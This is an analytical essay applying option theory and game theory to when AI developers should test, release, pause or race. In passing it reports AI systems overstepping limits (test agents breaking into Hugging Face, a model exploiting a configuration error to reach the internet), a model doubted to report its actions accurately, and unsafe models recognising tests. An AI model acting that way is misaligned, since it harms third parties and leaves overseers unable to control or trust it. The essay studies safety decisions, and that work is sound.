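The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between tests and real use, and notes that some models with similar benchmark scores differed greatly in reliability once people used them. Testing before release therefore provides real but limited information. It seems best at finding frequent failures in familiar uses and worst at finding rare or new ones, which are often the failures that make L large.

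### When the estimates are wrong

All of these hurdles depend on G, L and the accuracy of the tests, which a developer has to estimate. A waiting premium gives some protection against errors in those estimates. With one more test available, the hurdle is a belief of 0.97, and the true loss could be 3.8 times the estimate before release at that belief became a bad bet. On the last day, the hurdle is 0.90, and release at that belief is a bad bet if the developer has underestimated the loss at all.

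Suppose the true loss is 18 and the developer thinks it is 9. The expected net gain is still 0.46 if it releases at the earlier hurdle, but releasing at the last-day hurdle gives an expected net loss of 0.90. The developer's error is the same in both cases, but the deadline has removed the margin that covered it.

Underestimating the loss is also worse than overestimating it. A developer that is 92 percent sure of its model and estimates the loss at 9 will release on the last day. If the loss is actually 99, the expected result is −7.0. A developer that estimates the loss at 99 when it is actually 9 gives up an expected gain of 0.20.

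When the loss is uncertain, the break-even calculation should use the average loss, not the most likely one. If the loss has a 90 percent chance of being 9 and a 10 percent chance of being 999, the average is 108 and the break-even belief is 0.991. A developer that planned for the most likely case would use 0.90. The calculation should also use the average gain, though a revenue forecast is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 100.

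A developer that misjudges its tests will also misjudge how likely its model is to be safe. Suppose a developer is 88 percent sure that its model is safe and thinks that half of all unsafe models would fail the final test. If the model passes, the developer's belief rises to 93 percent and it releases the model. But if unsafe models recognize the test and 90 percent of them pass, the belief should rise only to 89 percent, and the release has an expected loss of 0.14. With more time, the developer might expose the mistake with a different test. If it shortens testing to keep ahead of a rival, it gives up that chance too.

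Sometimes a developer can't settle on a single probability. Suppose its experts offer two estimates, 0.85 and 0.95, and nobody knows which is better. Weighting them equally gives 0.90, at which release breaks even. A more cautious developer would judge the release by the lower estimate and hold the model back, a rule many economists consider reasonable when the odds are unknown. Holding back avoids an expected loss of 0.50 if the lower estimate is right, but gives up an expected gain of 0.50 if the higher one is.

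If there is time left, the developer may not have to choose between these rules. Suppose a study could settle which estimate is right, and waiting for it would reduce the payoff by the usual 10 percent. Waiting would then be worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.50, or about 0.23, while releasing immediately would be worth nothing. If the window closes before the study is finished, the developer has to choose a rule, and that choice determines whether it releases the model.

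## Choices that can and cannot be undone, and when to use a pause

A wrong choice matters less if the developer can reverse it. Exercising a stock option can end the holder's exposure to the stock. A put holder sells the stock at the strike price, and a call holder can sell the new shares the same day. With an AI model, most of the developer's exposure begins at release, and there is no market where the developer could sell that exposure.

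Some of the exposure begins before a model is released. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. Unlike an unexercised option, an unreleased model can hurt people, so a developer that waits still runs some risk.

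### What each act leaves behind

| Act | What the actor can take back | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted release (the model runs on the developer's computers) | Everyone's access, at once | Harm already done, and outputs that others have copied |
| Publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Almost nothing | Every downloaded copy, which its owner can alter |
| Pausing | The halt itself | Lost time and revenue, and perhaps a lost lead |
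| Letting a window lapse | Nothing, unless someone reopens the window | The loss of the right to act |

Hosted releases are the easiest to undo. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. If OpenAI had published the weights, people could have kept using the flattering version indefinitely.

OpenAI faced that problem a few months later with its first open-weight language models since 2019. It had planned to release them in July 2025 but postponed the release to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released the models on August 5, less than four weeks after announcing the delay.

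An irreversible release also calls for different tests, because other people can retrain the model. Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the larger of OpenAI's open models to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already released in hosted form, and added little to what other open models could do. The comparison with open models matters because publishing weights does little lasting harm if equally dangerous weights are already public.

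The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is less obvious because OpenAI would presumably have hosted the model, as it does its other flagship models, and could have withdrawn it after release. OpenAI still dropped the planned October launch after internal tests raised doubts about whether the model would stay within authorized limits and report its actions accurately, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). Both faults make a hosted release harder to undo. An agent that exceeds its authority can delete or leak data in minutes, and if it also misreports what it did, the developer may not find out in time to withdraw it.

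In the earlier example of one more test, with 95 percent confidence in the model, waiting for the result was worth 0.61 and an irrevocable release was worth 0.50. If the developer can host the model during the test and withdraw it after a failure, and any harm builds up evenly over time, hosting it immediately is worth 0.66. The developer gains an expected 0.05 during the test and keeps every later choice. But if more than about a quarter of the harm would happen as soon as the model is released, waiting is better. A developer can therefore accept weaker evidence for a hosted chatbot than for published weights, but a hosted agent with access to other people's computers may need evidence closer to the standard for published weights.

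Beaumont describes OpenAI's decision as a delay, while Geo News reports that OpenAI scrapped the launch. The difference has little effect on OpenAI's options, because the company kept the model and could still release it or a repaired version later.

### The value of learning before a final choice

Economists worked out the value of avoiding a final choice well before they applied option pricing to investment. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered choices like the one about the Everglades canal, where development would destroy a wild area and nobody yet knows how much people will value it. Claude Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showing that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible act too often.

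Arrow and Fisher called the missing term quasi-option value, the extra value of waiting when the planner will use what it learns instead of ignoring it. In the testing example, waiting and then releasing the model regardless of the result is worth 0.45. Waiting and using the result is worth 0.61, so the quasi-option value is 0.16. Delay lowers the value of release by 0.05, so waiting and using the result is worth 0.11 more than releasing immediately.

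Quasi-option value can be positive even when waiting is a mistake. If the developer is 98 percent sure that its model is safe, the test result is worth 0.04 but the delay loses 0.08. The developer should publish the weights now, although it can never recall them and would learn something useful by waiting.

### When both choices leave something permanent

Preserving the wild area leaves every later choice open, but few decisions about AI are that one-sided. Pindyck (2000), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, considers a government that may have to limit pollution. The policy's sunk costs, such as equipment that factories can't resell, are a reason to wait for better evidence, but the lasting damage from pollution is a reason to act before that evidence arrives.

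A rule for AI developers could involve the same conflict. Imagine that a government can order them to rebuild their data centers with stronger containment, at an unrecoverable cost of $6 billion. Next year's research has an even chance of showing that the danger is serious enough to justify the cost. If it does, a year without containment will have caused lasting harm of x billion dollars.

Ordering the work now costs $6 billion. Waiting has an expected cost of $3 billion for containment plus half of x, so the government should wait if x is below $6 billion and act now if it is higher. If developers could recover half of the containment cost when the danger proves minor, this threshold would fall to $3 billion. If society could instead repair half of the harm, it would rise to $12 billion. To decide whether to wait, the government therefore needs to know how large and how likely the permanent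 losses are on each side, not only that a choice is irreversible.

In Pindyck's model, greater uncertainty usually favors waiting, because adopting the policy commits its full cost at once while a short delay adds only a little pollution. This may not hold for AI, because someone could publish or steal a dangerous model's weights during a month's delay, which would do far more lasting damage than a month of emissions.

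On the last day of a release window, neither publishing the weights nor letting the window lapse can be undone. Waiting to learn more therefore has no quasi-option value, and the decision depends only on the break-even rule.

### A pause that can be lifted

OpenAI paused parts of its training twice in 2026. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It also held off on its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's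 *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). By then OpenAI had tightened its security and barred internet access, Reuters reports.

OpenAI kept the right to train and release its models throughout, but it lost time. It writes that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring also uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

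A developer that pauses can still deploy later, but one that publishes a model's weights can no longer stop people from using it. The table gives the probability of danger above which a developer should pause, if the test and payoffs are the same as before and testing continues at the same speed during the pause.

| | Developer can still pause after the test | Last chance to pause |
|---|---|---|
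| Permanent halt | 16% | 10% |
| Pause that the developer can lift after the test | 10% | 3% |

In the bottom left case, the developer will have the same choices after the test whether or not it pauses now, so it only has to decide whether continuing until then is a good bet. With a gain of 1 against a loss of 9, it is a good bet only if the chance of the loss is below 10 percent. In the bottom right case, continuing commits the developer to the full risk, while pausing keeps both choices open. The 3 percent figure follows from the 97 percent hurdle for an irrevocable release, since a 97 percent chance of the gain leaves a 3 percent chance of the loss.

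As the chance to pause closes, the evidence needed to justify pausing falls to the break-even level in both rows. That level is much lower when the developer can lift the pause, because the developer then loses only time if the model turns out to be safe. If the developer also permanently loses a tenth of the gain from a safe model by pausing, perhaps because its lead shrinks, the 3 percent figure rises to 5 percent.

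Some pauses might prove hard to lift. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could turn into a permanent ban, or that officials could keep extending it without ever deciding to. One reason is procrastination. A government could keep delaying the launch of a powerful AI system, much as a person who wants to swim may keep putting off getting into cold water. A government that thinks its pause may become permanent should require more than the 3 percent probability of danger before pausing, and up to 10 percent if it is sure the pause will be permanent.

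### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom's comparison of launching superintelligence now or never put the break-even risk at about 97 percent. The timing version allows a launch at any date t. People now alive die at a rate m₀ of 1 in 40 a year, which falls to a rate m₁ of 1 in 1,400 after a successful launch. A failed launch kills everyone. The probability of failure starts at p₀ and shrinks at a rate r as safety work progresses. Expected remaining years of life are then

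E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term covers the years before the launch. The second covers the years after it, for people who survive both the wait and the launch. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

This p* is a hurdle in the sense used in options theory. It is well below the 97 percent break-even level because waiting makes the launch safer, and it doesn't depend on the starting risk. The table applies the formula to several rates of safety progress.

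| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Risk at which to launch (p*) | 69% | 19% | 3% | 1% |

If the risk starts at 50 percent and progress cuts it by a tenth each year, launching on the best date in the model still carries a 19 percent chance of killing everyone. Discounting future years at 3 percent a year would lengthen the wait before launch from 9.4 to 11.3 years and lower the risk to 15 percent.

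Safety progress probably won't be steady, so Bostrom divides the time before launch into phases. In phase 1, developers can't yet deploy AGI (roughly, AI with human-level general ability), and researchers can study only weaker systems. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause during which researchers have the finished system. Safety progress is very fast for the first weeks or months (phase 2a), fast for about another year (2b), moderate for several years (2c) and very slow after that (2d).

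Suppose, for example, that risk falls at a yearly rate of 90 percent for the first four months of phase 2, 50 percent for the next year and 10 percent after that. If it starts at 20 percent, it drops to 9.3 percent after four months and 4.6 percent after 16. This is still above the 3 percent hurdle for fast progress, so it is better to wait until fast progress ends at 16 months. The risk is then far below the 19 percent hurdle for moderate progress, so the launch should follow immediately. With these rates, the best pause is 16 months for any starting risk from about 15 to 80 percent.

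Bostrom tries several sets of rates and finds that the best pause often lasts months or a few years. If developers can also speed up phase 1, doing so is often best in the model, because time spent with the finished system improves safety more than time spent before it exists. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should finish the system quickly and then pause before deploying it.

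Another version adds safety tests. The risk at the start of phase 2 is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, and developers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe has a 30 percent chance of failing each test. The average risk is 50 percent at the start and 40 percent by the first test. Passing that test lowers the estimate to 24 percent, and failing it raises the estimate to 64 percent. The best plan bases the launch decision on the test results instead of a fixed date, and in most cases the launch comes within a year or two unless the system started out very dangerous. The tests can expose a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, a difference that would decide many real launches.

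### Whose lives the model counts

Bostrom focuses on people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that many people, himself included, also care about future generations. He adds that most people would refuse the model's gambles if asked. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper, but Haggstrom argues that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence.

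Bostrom considers people's concern for others, but only for others now alive. The old may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, and the young an earlier one for the sake of their parents, so he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. He leaves future generations for later work and writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He has also told critics that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, only as one part of a more plausible view.

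That is a fair defense of studying the premise, but it doesn't help a government decide when to allow a launch. Let W be the value of humanity's survival beyond the people now alive, measured in years of life per living person. If humanity would survive without superintelligence, launching now beats never launching only when the risk is below 1,360/(1,400 + W). This threshold is the familiar 97 percent when W is zero, 49 percent when W is 1,400, about 9 percent when W is 14,000 and about 1 percent when W is 140,000.

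The argument for a late pause mostly still holds after this change, because it depends on when safety work is most productive, but the argument for a short pause does not. With W at 14,000, the developer in the phase example should keep waiting after 16 months, when the risk is 4.6 percent, for about ten more years until the risk falls below 2 percent.

The model omits other factors that affect how long a pause should last. It treats death as the worst outcome, although a failed launch could lead to something worse. Better medicine could make waiting less harmful. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that aging would slow by 90 percent within five years, a launch 50 years from now might be best. But a shorter pause would be better if weaker AI systems made the world more dangerous during the pause.

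### Saving the pause for later

If safety work is most productive late, a government that can pause AI development only once should probably save its pause. Under the rates assumed above, a four-month pause at the start of phase 2 would cut a 20 percent risk by about 11 percentage points. Four extra months in phase 1, with progress of 10 percent a year, would cut it by less than one point. But a government that waits may lose the chance to pause.

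Say that a pause in 18 months would be worth three times as much as one now. Waiting then pays only if the window has more than a one-third chance of still being open. With a constant closing hazard h per month, the condition is

3e^(−18h) > 1, so h < ln(3)/18 ≈ 0.061

The highest acceptable hazard is therefore about 6.1 percent a month, at which the window stays open for about 16 months on average. The limit falls to 3.9 percent if the later pause is worth only twice as much, and rises to 12.8 percent if it is worth ten times as much. Including any harm that an earlier pause would have prevented would lower these limits. The figures also assume no last call, although having one would make waiting much safer.

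A government may also be able to pause more than once. Bostrom worries that people will think an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one. If an early pause would halve the chance of a later one, rather than rule it out, waiting is better than pausing now only while the hazard is below about 2.3 percent a month. If it would reduce that chance by less than a third, the government should pause now whatever the hazard, as long as pausing now has a positive net value.

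OpenAI paused in August and again in September, which suggests that a company can repeat its own pauses. Both pauses were short, though, and each followed an incident that made the reason obvious. A long national or international halt would be harder to repeat. Bostrom considers a pause by a leading developer relatively attractive because it ends when a competitor catches up, although with today's short leads that would happen soon.

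### What might close the window

The first thing that could close the window is the spread of AI models and computing power. Governments can most easily enforce a halt while only a few companies can train frontier models. OpenAI argues in a cybersecurity plan that advanced capabilities won't stay with a few American labs for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier and become widely available. Lehane is OpenAI's head of global affairs, and the company wants national rules that would also apply to its closest rivals, but the prediction is plausible without taking OpenAI's word for it.

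Better algorithms could have the same effect even if no one bought another chip. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, the same performance would require about a fifth as much computing power after 18 months, and inspectors would have to watch much smaller data centers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a global ban should therefore cover research into better algorithms as well as large collections of chips. In the most extreme case Bostrom describes, people could eventually run dangerous models on consumer hardware, beyond any government's control.

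This kind of window closes gradually. If easier training made the later pause half as effective, it would be worth 1.5 times as much as an early one instead of three times, and the highest acceptable hazard would drop from 6.1 to 2.3 percent a month. But algorithms and hardware can also improve during an early pause. Bostrom warns that when it ends, developers could use the accumulated improvements all at once, so that AI advances more abruptly than it would have without the pause. A halt that covers only large training runs therefore seems a poor way to gain many years.

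Political support can disappear much faster. Lehane describes "a closing window to establish durable safeguards" before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it, and urges Congress to act before it adjourns. Bostrom says later warnings may lose credibility if calls for a pause are ignored and no catastrophe follows.

But political windows can reopen. Lehane reports that OpenAI now supports some California bills it hadn't endorsed before, because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. The incidents of 2026 probably made a pause easier to propose than a year earlier. A government that misses one opening may get another after the next serious incident, though by then some of the harm it wanted to prevent may already have happened.

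None of these arguments establishes the monthly chance of losing the window for a pause. A rate of 6.1 percent would mean a two-thirds chance of losing it within 18 months. The spread of chips and algorithms alone seems unlikely to make every useful pause impossible that quickly, but political support might well disappear in that time. A government can reduce the risk of losing the window without pausing yet. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) recommends building an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development. It would take time and money to build, and officials could misuse it, but a government that had one could wait for stronger evidence before ordering a halt.

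## Rivals who may deploy first

Unlike a government, which can build an off switch for the companies it regulates, a developer has no way to stop its competitors. If a rival might release a similar model first, the developer's deadline is the rival's launch rather than a fixed date. In the earlier model, rivals arrived at random times that didn't depend on the developer's plans. But real rivals watch each other. If one developer plans a release for June, the other may choose May, which gives the first a reason to choose April. Economists call this preemption, and it can make both developers act long before either wanted to.

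### How a race brings the date forward

Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole worked out in 1985 where this process stops. Steg (2018), in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, illustrates their model with an example that has no uncertainty about the future, in which two firms can each adopt a new technology once. The cost of adopting starts at 1 and falls by 8 percent a year, and the interest rate is 2 percent. A firm earns 0.03 a year while it is the only adopter, and each firm earns 0.012 a year once both have adopted.

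The solution starts with the follower, the firm that adopts second. Waiting another year saves the follower about 10 percent of the technology's cost, from the falling price and the interest, but loses it 0.012 in income. It should adopt after 26.5 years, when the technology costs 0.12 and the saving has shrunk to 0.012. The leader's income is 0.03 a year, so a firm that was certain to go first would adopt after 15 years, at a cost of 0.30.

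Neither firm can be certain of that. If one plans to adopt in year 15, the other gains by adopting slightly earlier and taking the high income for itself. The first firm can then move its own date forward, and the two can keep undercutting each other this way. Each move makes leading less valuable, because the technology is more expensive at earlier dates, but doesn't change the value of following. The process stops when the adoption date reaches year 7.2, where leading and following are worth the same. The technology then costs 0.56, nearly twice what a leader with no need to hurry would have paid.

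In today's money, a firm certain to lead would have gained 0.36, but in the race each firm gains 0.28. The leader gains no more than the follower because moving early uses up its whole advantage.

### What remains of the waiting premium

Steven Grenadier (1996), Helen Weeds (2002), and Kuno Huisman and Peter Kort (2003) combined races of this kind with option pricing. As an example, suppose that in the benchmark with a 4 percent interest rate, a 4 percent dividend yield and 20 percent volatility, the project costs 1. It is worth V to a firm that has it alone, and kV to each firm once both have invested.

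The follower has no one left to race, so it waits for the usual hurdle of twice the cost. That means kV must reach 2. Below that level, the two positions are worth

Leading: V − 1 − k(1 − k)V²/2

Following: k²V²/4

The last term in the leader's value is the income it expects to lose when the follower arrives. The two values are equal when V is 2/(2 − k), and this is the hurdle in a race.

| Value each firm keeps once both have invested | Hurdle for the first firm | Hurdle for the second firm |
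|---|---|---|
| 100% (no competition) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 1.60 | 2.67 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 4.00 |
| 25% | 1.14 | 8.00 |
| 0% (winner takes all) | 1.00 | Never invests |

If the winner takes everything, the waiting premium disappears, as it does on the last day of a lease. If the second firm can still earn something, part of the premium remains. A rival lowers the hurdle to a level that stays the same over time, whereas the hurdle falls as an expiry date approaches.

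Higher volatility still makes the first firm wait longer in this kind of race. If volatility rises from 20 to 30 percent and k is 50 percent, the first firm's hurdle rises from 1.33 to 1.74. At 30 percent, a firm without a rival would wait until 2.76. The added volatility makes the follower's option more valuable, so a firm has less to fear from losing the race.

In this model, the first firm to invest also never does so at an expected loss. A follower can always decide not to invest, so following is worth at least zero, and a firm will lead only if leading is worth at least as much as following. At the hurdle of 1.33, the leader's expected gain is 0.11.

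Both firms can still lose out by investing at the same moment. Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, call this risk one of the key aspects of such races and note that many models avoid it with an artificial rule, such as a coin toss. Suppose k is 50 percent and V is already 2 when the race begins. Leading is then worth 0.50, following is worth 0.25, and investing together is worth nothing. Fudenberg and Tirole model the race as a series of extremely fast rounds. In this example, each firm invests with a probability of one half per round until at least one does, so they invest together one time in three.

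If the race instead begins at a low value that rises gradually to 1.33, the risk of a simultaneous launch disappears. A sudden opening is therefore more dangerous than a gradual one. If a regulator lifted a ban when two developers had finished models, they might release them at the same time, even though each would have preferred releasing second to releasing together.

### When firms wait too long

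Competition doesn't always hurry firms. In a second example from Steg, each firm already earns 0.006 a year from an older product and loses that income when the other adopts the new technology. The first to adopt earns 0.022 a year while it is the only adopter, and the other figures stay the same. If the firms raced, the first would adopt after 13.1 years and each would gain 0.35. If both wait 35.2 years and then adopt together, each gains 0.42. Neither can do better by adopting earlier on its own, since the best-timed early adoption is worth only 0.41.

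Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Weeds found that firms in research races similarly delay together when volatility and technical risk are high. She compares them to marathon runners who all hold back and put off the sprint.

The delay can be even longer when moving second is better than moving first. Suppose two developers have models so alike that either both are safe or neither is. Each developer is 92 percent sure that the models are safe, gains 1 from a safe release and bears the full harm of 9 from an unsafe one. Releasing first has an expected gain of 0.20. A developer that lets the other go first will learn whether the models are safe before releasing its own. Even if it then gets only half the usual gain, its expected gain is 0.46.

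Riedel and Steg, like the studies of neighboring gas wells, call this a war of attrition. Suppose delay reduces all payoffs by 1 percent a week. Each developer will keep waiting only if it expects the other to release with a probability of about 0.8 percent a week. The first release then comes after 65 weeks on average. On average, the delay destroys about 39 percent of what the two could have gained together, and neither does better than if it had released first on day one.

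That delay is wasteful only because nobody learns anything during it. If both developers kept testing, some of the 65 weeks might be well spent. The example also assumes that the developer that causes the harm bears the loss. If an unsafe release harmed both developers equally, waiting would no longer protect a developer from its rival's release.

### A race in which everyone shares the loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries racing to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I. With probability p the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the follower receives a share S. With probability 1 − p it causes a catastrophe in which each country loses D, whoever deployed it. The chance of safety grows with research time τ as p = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of safety research.

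The two positions are worth

Leading: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Following: SpV − (1 − p)D

The expected catastrophe, (1 − p)D, appears in both lines, so it drops out when a country compares them. Leading is better once V exceeds the preemption threshold:

V = I/((1 − 2S)p)

Tan also calculates a survival threshold, the value at which leading has an expected gain of zero:

V = (I + (1 − p)D)/((1 − S)p)

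With I = 1, S = 0, p = 0.8 and D = 20, the preemption threshold is 1.25 and the survival threshold is 6.25. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", where a country prefers deploying to being second even though it expects a net loss from deploying. If V is 3, for example, leading is worth −2.6 and following is worth −4. Doubling D to 40 raises the survival threshold to 11.25 but leaves the preemption threshold at 1.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without delaying deployment.

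Ordinary preemption never leads a firm to move at an expected loss, because the firm can let a rival go first and lose nothing. With AI deployment, letting a rival go first can mean a large loss. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds back normally survives. The harm from a nuclear war then counts only against striking, so the worse the war would be, the higher the threshold for a first strike.

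The cancellation depends on both countries' AGI being equally safe. If a country believes its own system is safer, it has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. In the example, a country that believes its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 75 percent has a preemption threshold of zero instead of 1.25. It would deploy an AGI with no economic value just to keep the rival from deploying first. By the same formula, a country that thinks the rival's system is 5 points safer than its own has a threshold of 2.5.

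Tan proposes changing the payoffs. In the example, the suicide region disappears if the follower is guaranteed about 44 percent of the prize, for instance by a profit-sharing treaty. It also disappears if the leader risks a private penalty of 40, which is twice the cost of a global catastrophe (D). Tan acknowledges that nobody could post that much collateral, but smaller penalties still help. A penalty of 5 would double the preemption threshold to 2.5.

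### What the thresholds leave out

Tan compares leading with following, but if neither country has deployed, both can also wait. If V is 3 and nobody deploys, both countries get 0, which is better than the −2.6 from leading or the −4 from following. A country that expected its rival to wait would therefore wait too, so both the race and joint restraint are stable outcomes. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon (2025) also found joint restraint in a related model when the harm from misalignment exceeds the benefit of moving first.

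The thresholds also leave out volatility and the time left. Tan's model includes a randomly moving V, but Tan derives both thresholds by comparing payoffs once, at the moment of deployment, and leaves the value of the option to wait to future research. The thresholds fall over time because p rises as research makes AGI safer, and they would fall in the same way if the race had no end date. If p reaches 0.8 after a certain amount of research, it was 0.55 after half that amount, when the preemption threshold was 1.81 and the survival threshold was 18.

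The survival threshold is only a break-even level, so a country with time to wait should demand more. With the benchmark's interest rate, dividend yield and volatility, it would wait for a value of 12.5, twice the survival threshold, and longer still if research kept improving p. Tan argues that a country could return to the survival threshold if inspections proved that its rival was far behind, but that country would have enough time to wait for the higher value.

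The model therefore shows that fear of a rival can keep the hurdle low throughout a race, even below the level at which deployment would be worthwhile if nobody else deployed. This conclusion is narrower than the claim that a closing window lowers the hurdle.

### If the rival won't wait

Tan responds to the point about joint waiting that the race has already begun, so the rival's continued acceleration is the default. If the rival is certain to deploy, a payoff of 0 isn't available, and the right comparison is between −2.6 and −4. This is a serious reply, and it makes the argument depend on how certain the rival is to deploy.

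Let q be the probability that the rival deploys if the country waits, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys. With S = 0, waiting is worth −q(1 − p)D, so deploying first is better only if

q > 1 − (pV − I)/((1 − p)D)

In the example with V = 3, the country must be more than 65 percent sure that its rival will deploy. If D is 200, it must be more than 96.5 percent sure, and if D is 2,000, more than 99.6 percent. The size of the catastrophe thus cancels out only if the rival is certain to deploy; otherwise, a larger catastrophe is a stronger reason to wait. Anything the country could learn or repair while waiting would raise these thresholds.

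The reply also rests on the assumption that deploying first prevents the rival from deploying. That may be true of an AGI powerful enough to dominate every competitor, but releasing today's frontier models doesn't stop other companies from releasing theirs. Suppose each release independently has a 20 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, and the rival will release regardless. A second release raises the total chance from 20 to 36 percent, which adds an expected loss of 3.2. The second developer could gain at most 1.4, so it shouldn't release. If the two models would fail for the same reasons, the added risk would be smaller and might be worth taking.

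If a rival has committed to a fixed launch date, the race becomes an ordinary deadline again, and neither side has a reason to keep moving its date earlier in response to the other. If deploying first stops the rival and p stays at 0.8, the benchmark hurdle is about 1.45 a month before the rival's date and falls to 1.25 on the last day. The hurdle falls as it does for an expiring option, but it ends at the preemption threshold instead of the survival threshold because the alternative to acting is now a rival's launch.

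If a rival has fixed its launch date, a developer should ask how much testing can finish before then. But announcing an earlier launch may simply bring the rival's launch forward too if the rival reacts to the developer's plans.

### Did competition shorten safety testing?

The best-known case is OpenAI's cuts to safety testing, which the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025. Testers sometimes had less than a week to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called the change reckless. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter and also described fewer resources for testing. Both articles present the cuts as part of a race with other developers.

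Johannes Heidecke, one of OpenAI's safety leaders, defended the company's approach, saying that automated testing strikes "a good balance" (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). Automation can fit many more tests into a week, so the length of testing alone doesn't show how much less OpenAI learned. GPT-4, the model used for comparison, may also have been tested for an unusually long time.

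If competition did cause the change, the accounts fit a low hurdle better than a falling one. With a falling hurdle, a developer would test at length in quiet periods and cut testing short just before a rival's expected launch, but the accounts describe testing that had become shorter in general. They don't show how much of the change came from rivals and how much from better tools, and they all rely on one newspaper's sources.

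More recent events point the other way. OpenAI paused training in September and then dropped its planned October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese news report. The same report says Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining did not follow a safety incident. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes Anthropic as also holding back the general release of new advanced models, which would be a larger step.

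Tan predicts that even a serious accident (a "warning shot") will do little to slow a race unless it changes the payoffs. OpenAI's pauses followed accidents and came without any new penalty or treaty, so they are some evidence against applying that prediction to companies today. But the pauses lasted only weeks, and the leading companies are usually a few months apart at most. A developer that falls a few weeks behind can still expect many customers, so S is well above zero. In Tan's example, a follower's share of 45 percent would raise the preemption threshold to 12.5, above the survival threshold, so there would be no reason to rush. The pauses therefore fit Tan's formula with a large S, and they are little evidence of what a developer would do if it believed second place was worthless.

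### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some developers' safety policies take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets safeguards for models that could help people cause severe harm with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks, or that could speed up AI research. OpenAI may lower those safeguards if it confirms that another developer has built or released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

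OpenAI justifies this clause on the grounds that its safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous model is available elsewhere. This argument differs from preemption because it doesn't depend on OpenAI losing a market. In the earlier release example, a safe model gained 1 and an unsafe one lost 9. If a rival's model would already cause two thirds of that harm, an unsafe release adds only 3, and the break-even belief that the model is safe falls from 0.90 to 0.75. If the rival has also taken half of the gain, the break-even belief is 0.86. The clause could therefore be reasonable even for a developer that cared only about the public.

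The condition about staying more protective could still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards substantially. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 percent of attempted misuse and a rival released a model whose safeguards stopped 80 percent, OpenAI could meet the condition by stopping 81 percent. The minimum would therefore depend on the least careful developer with a comparable model, and most of the protection would have to come from the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI itself judges. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared, including from Max Tegmark, president of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

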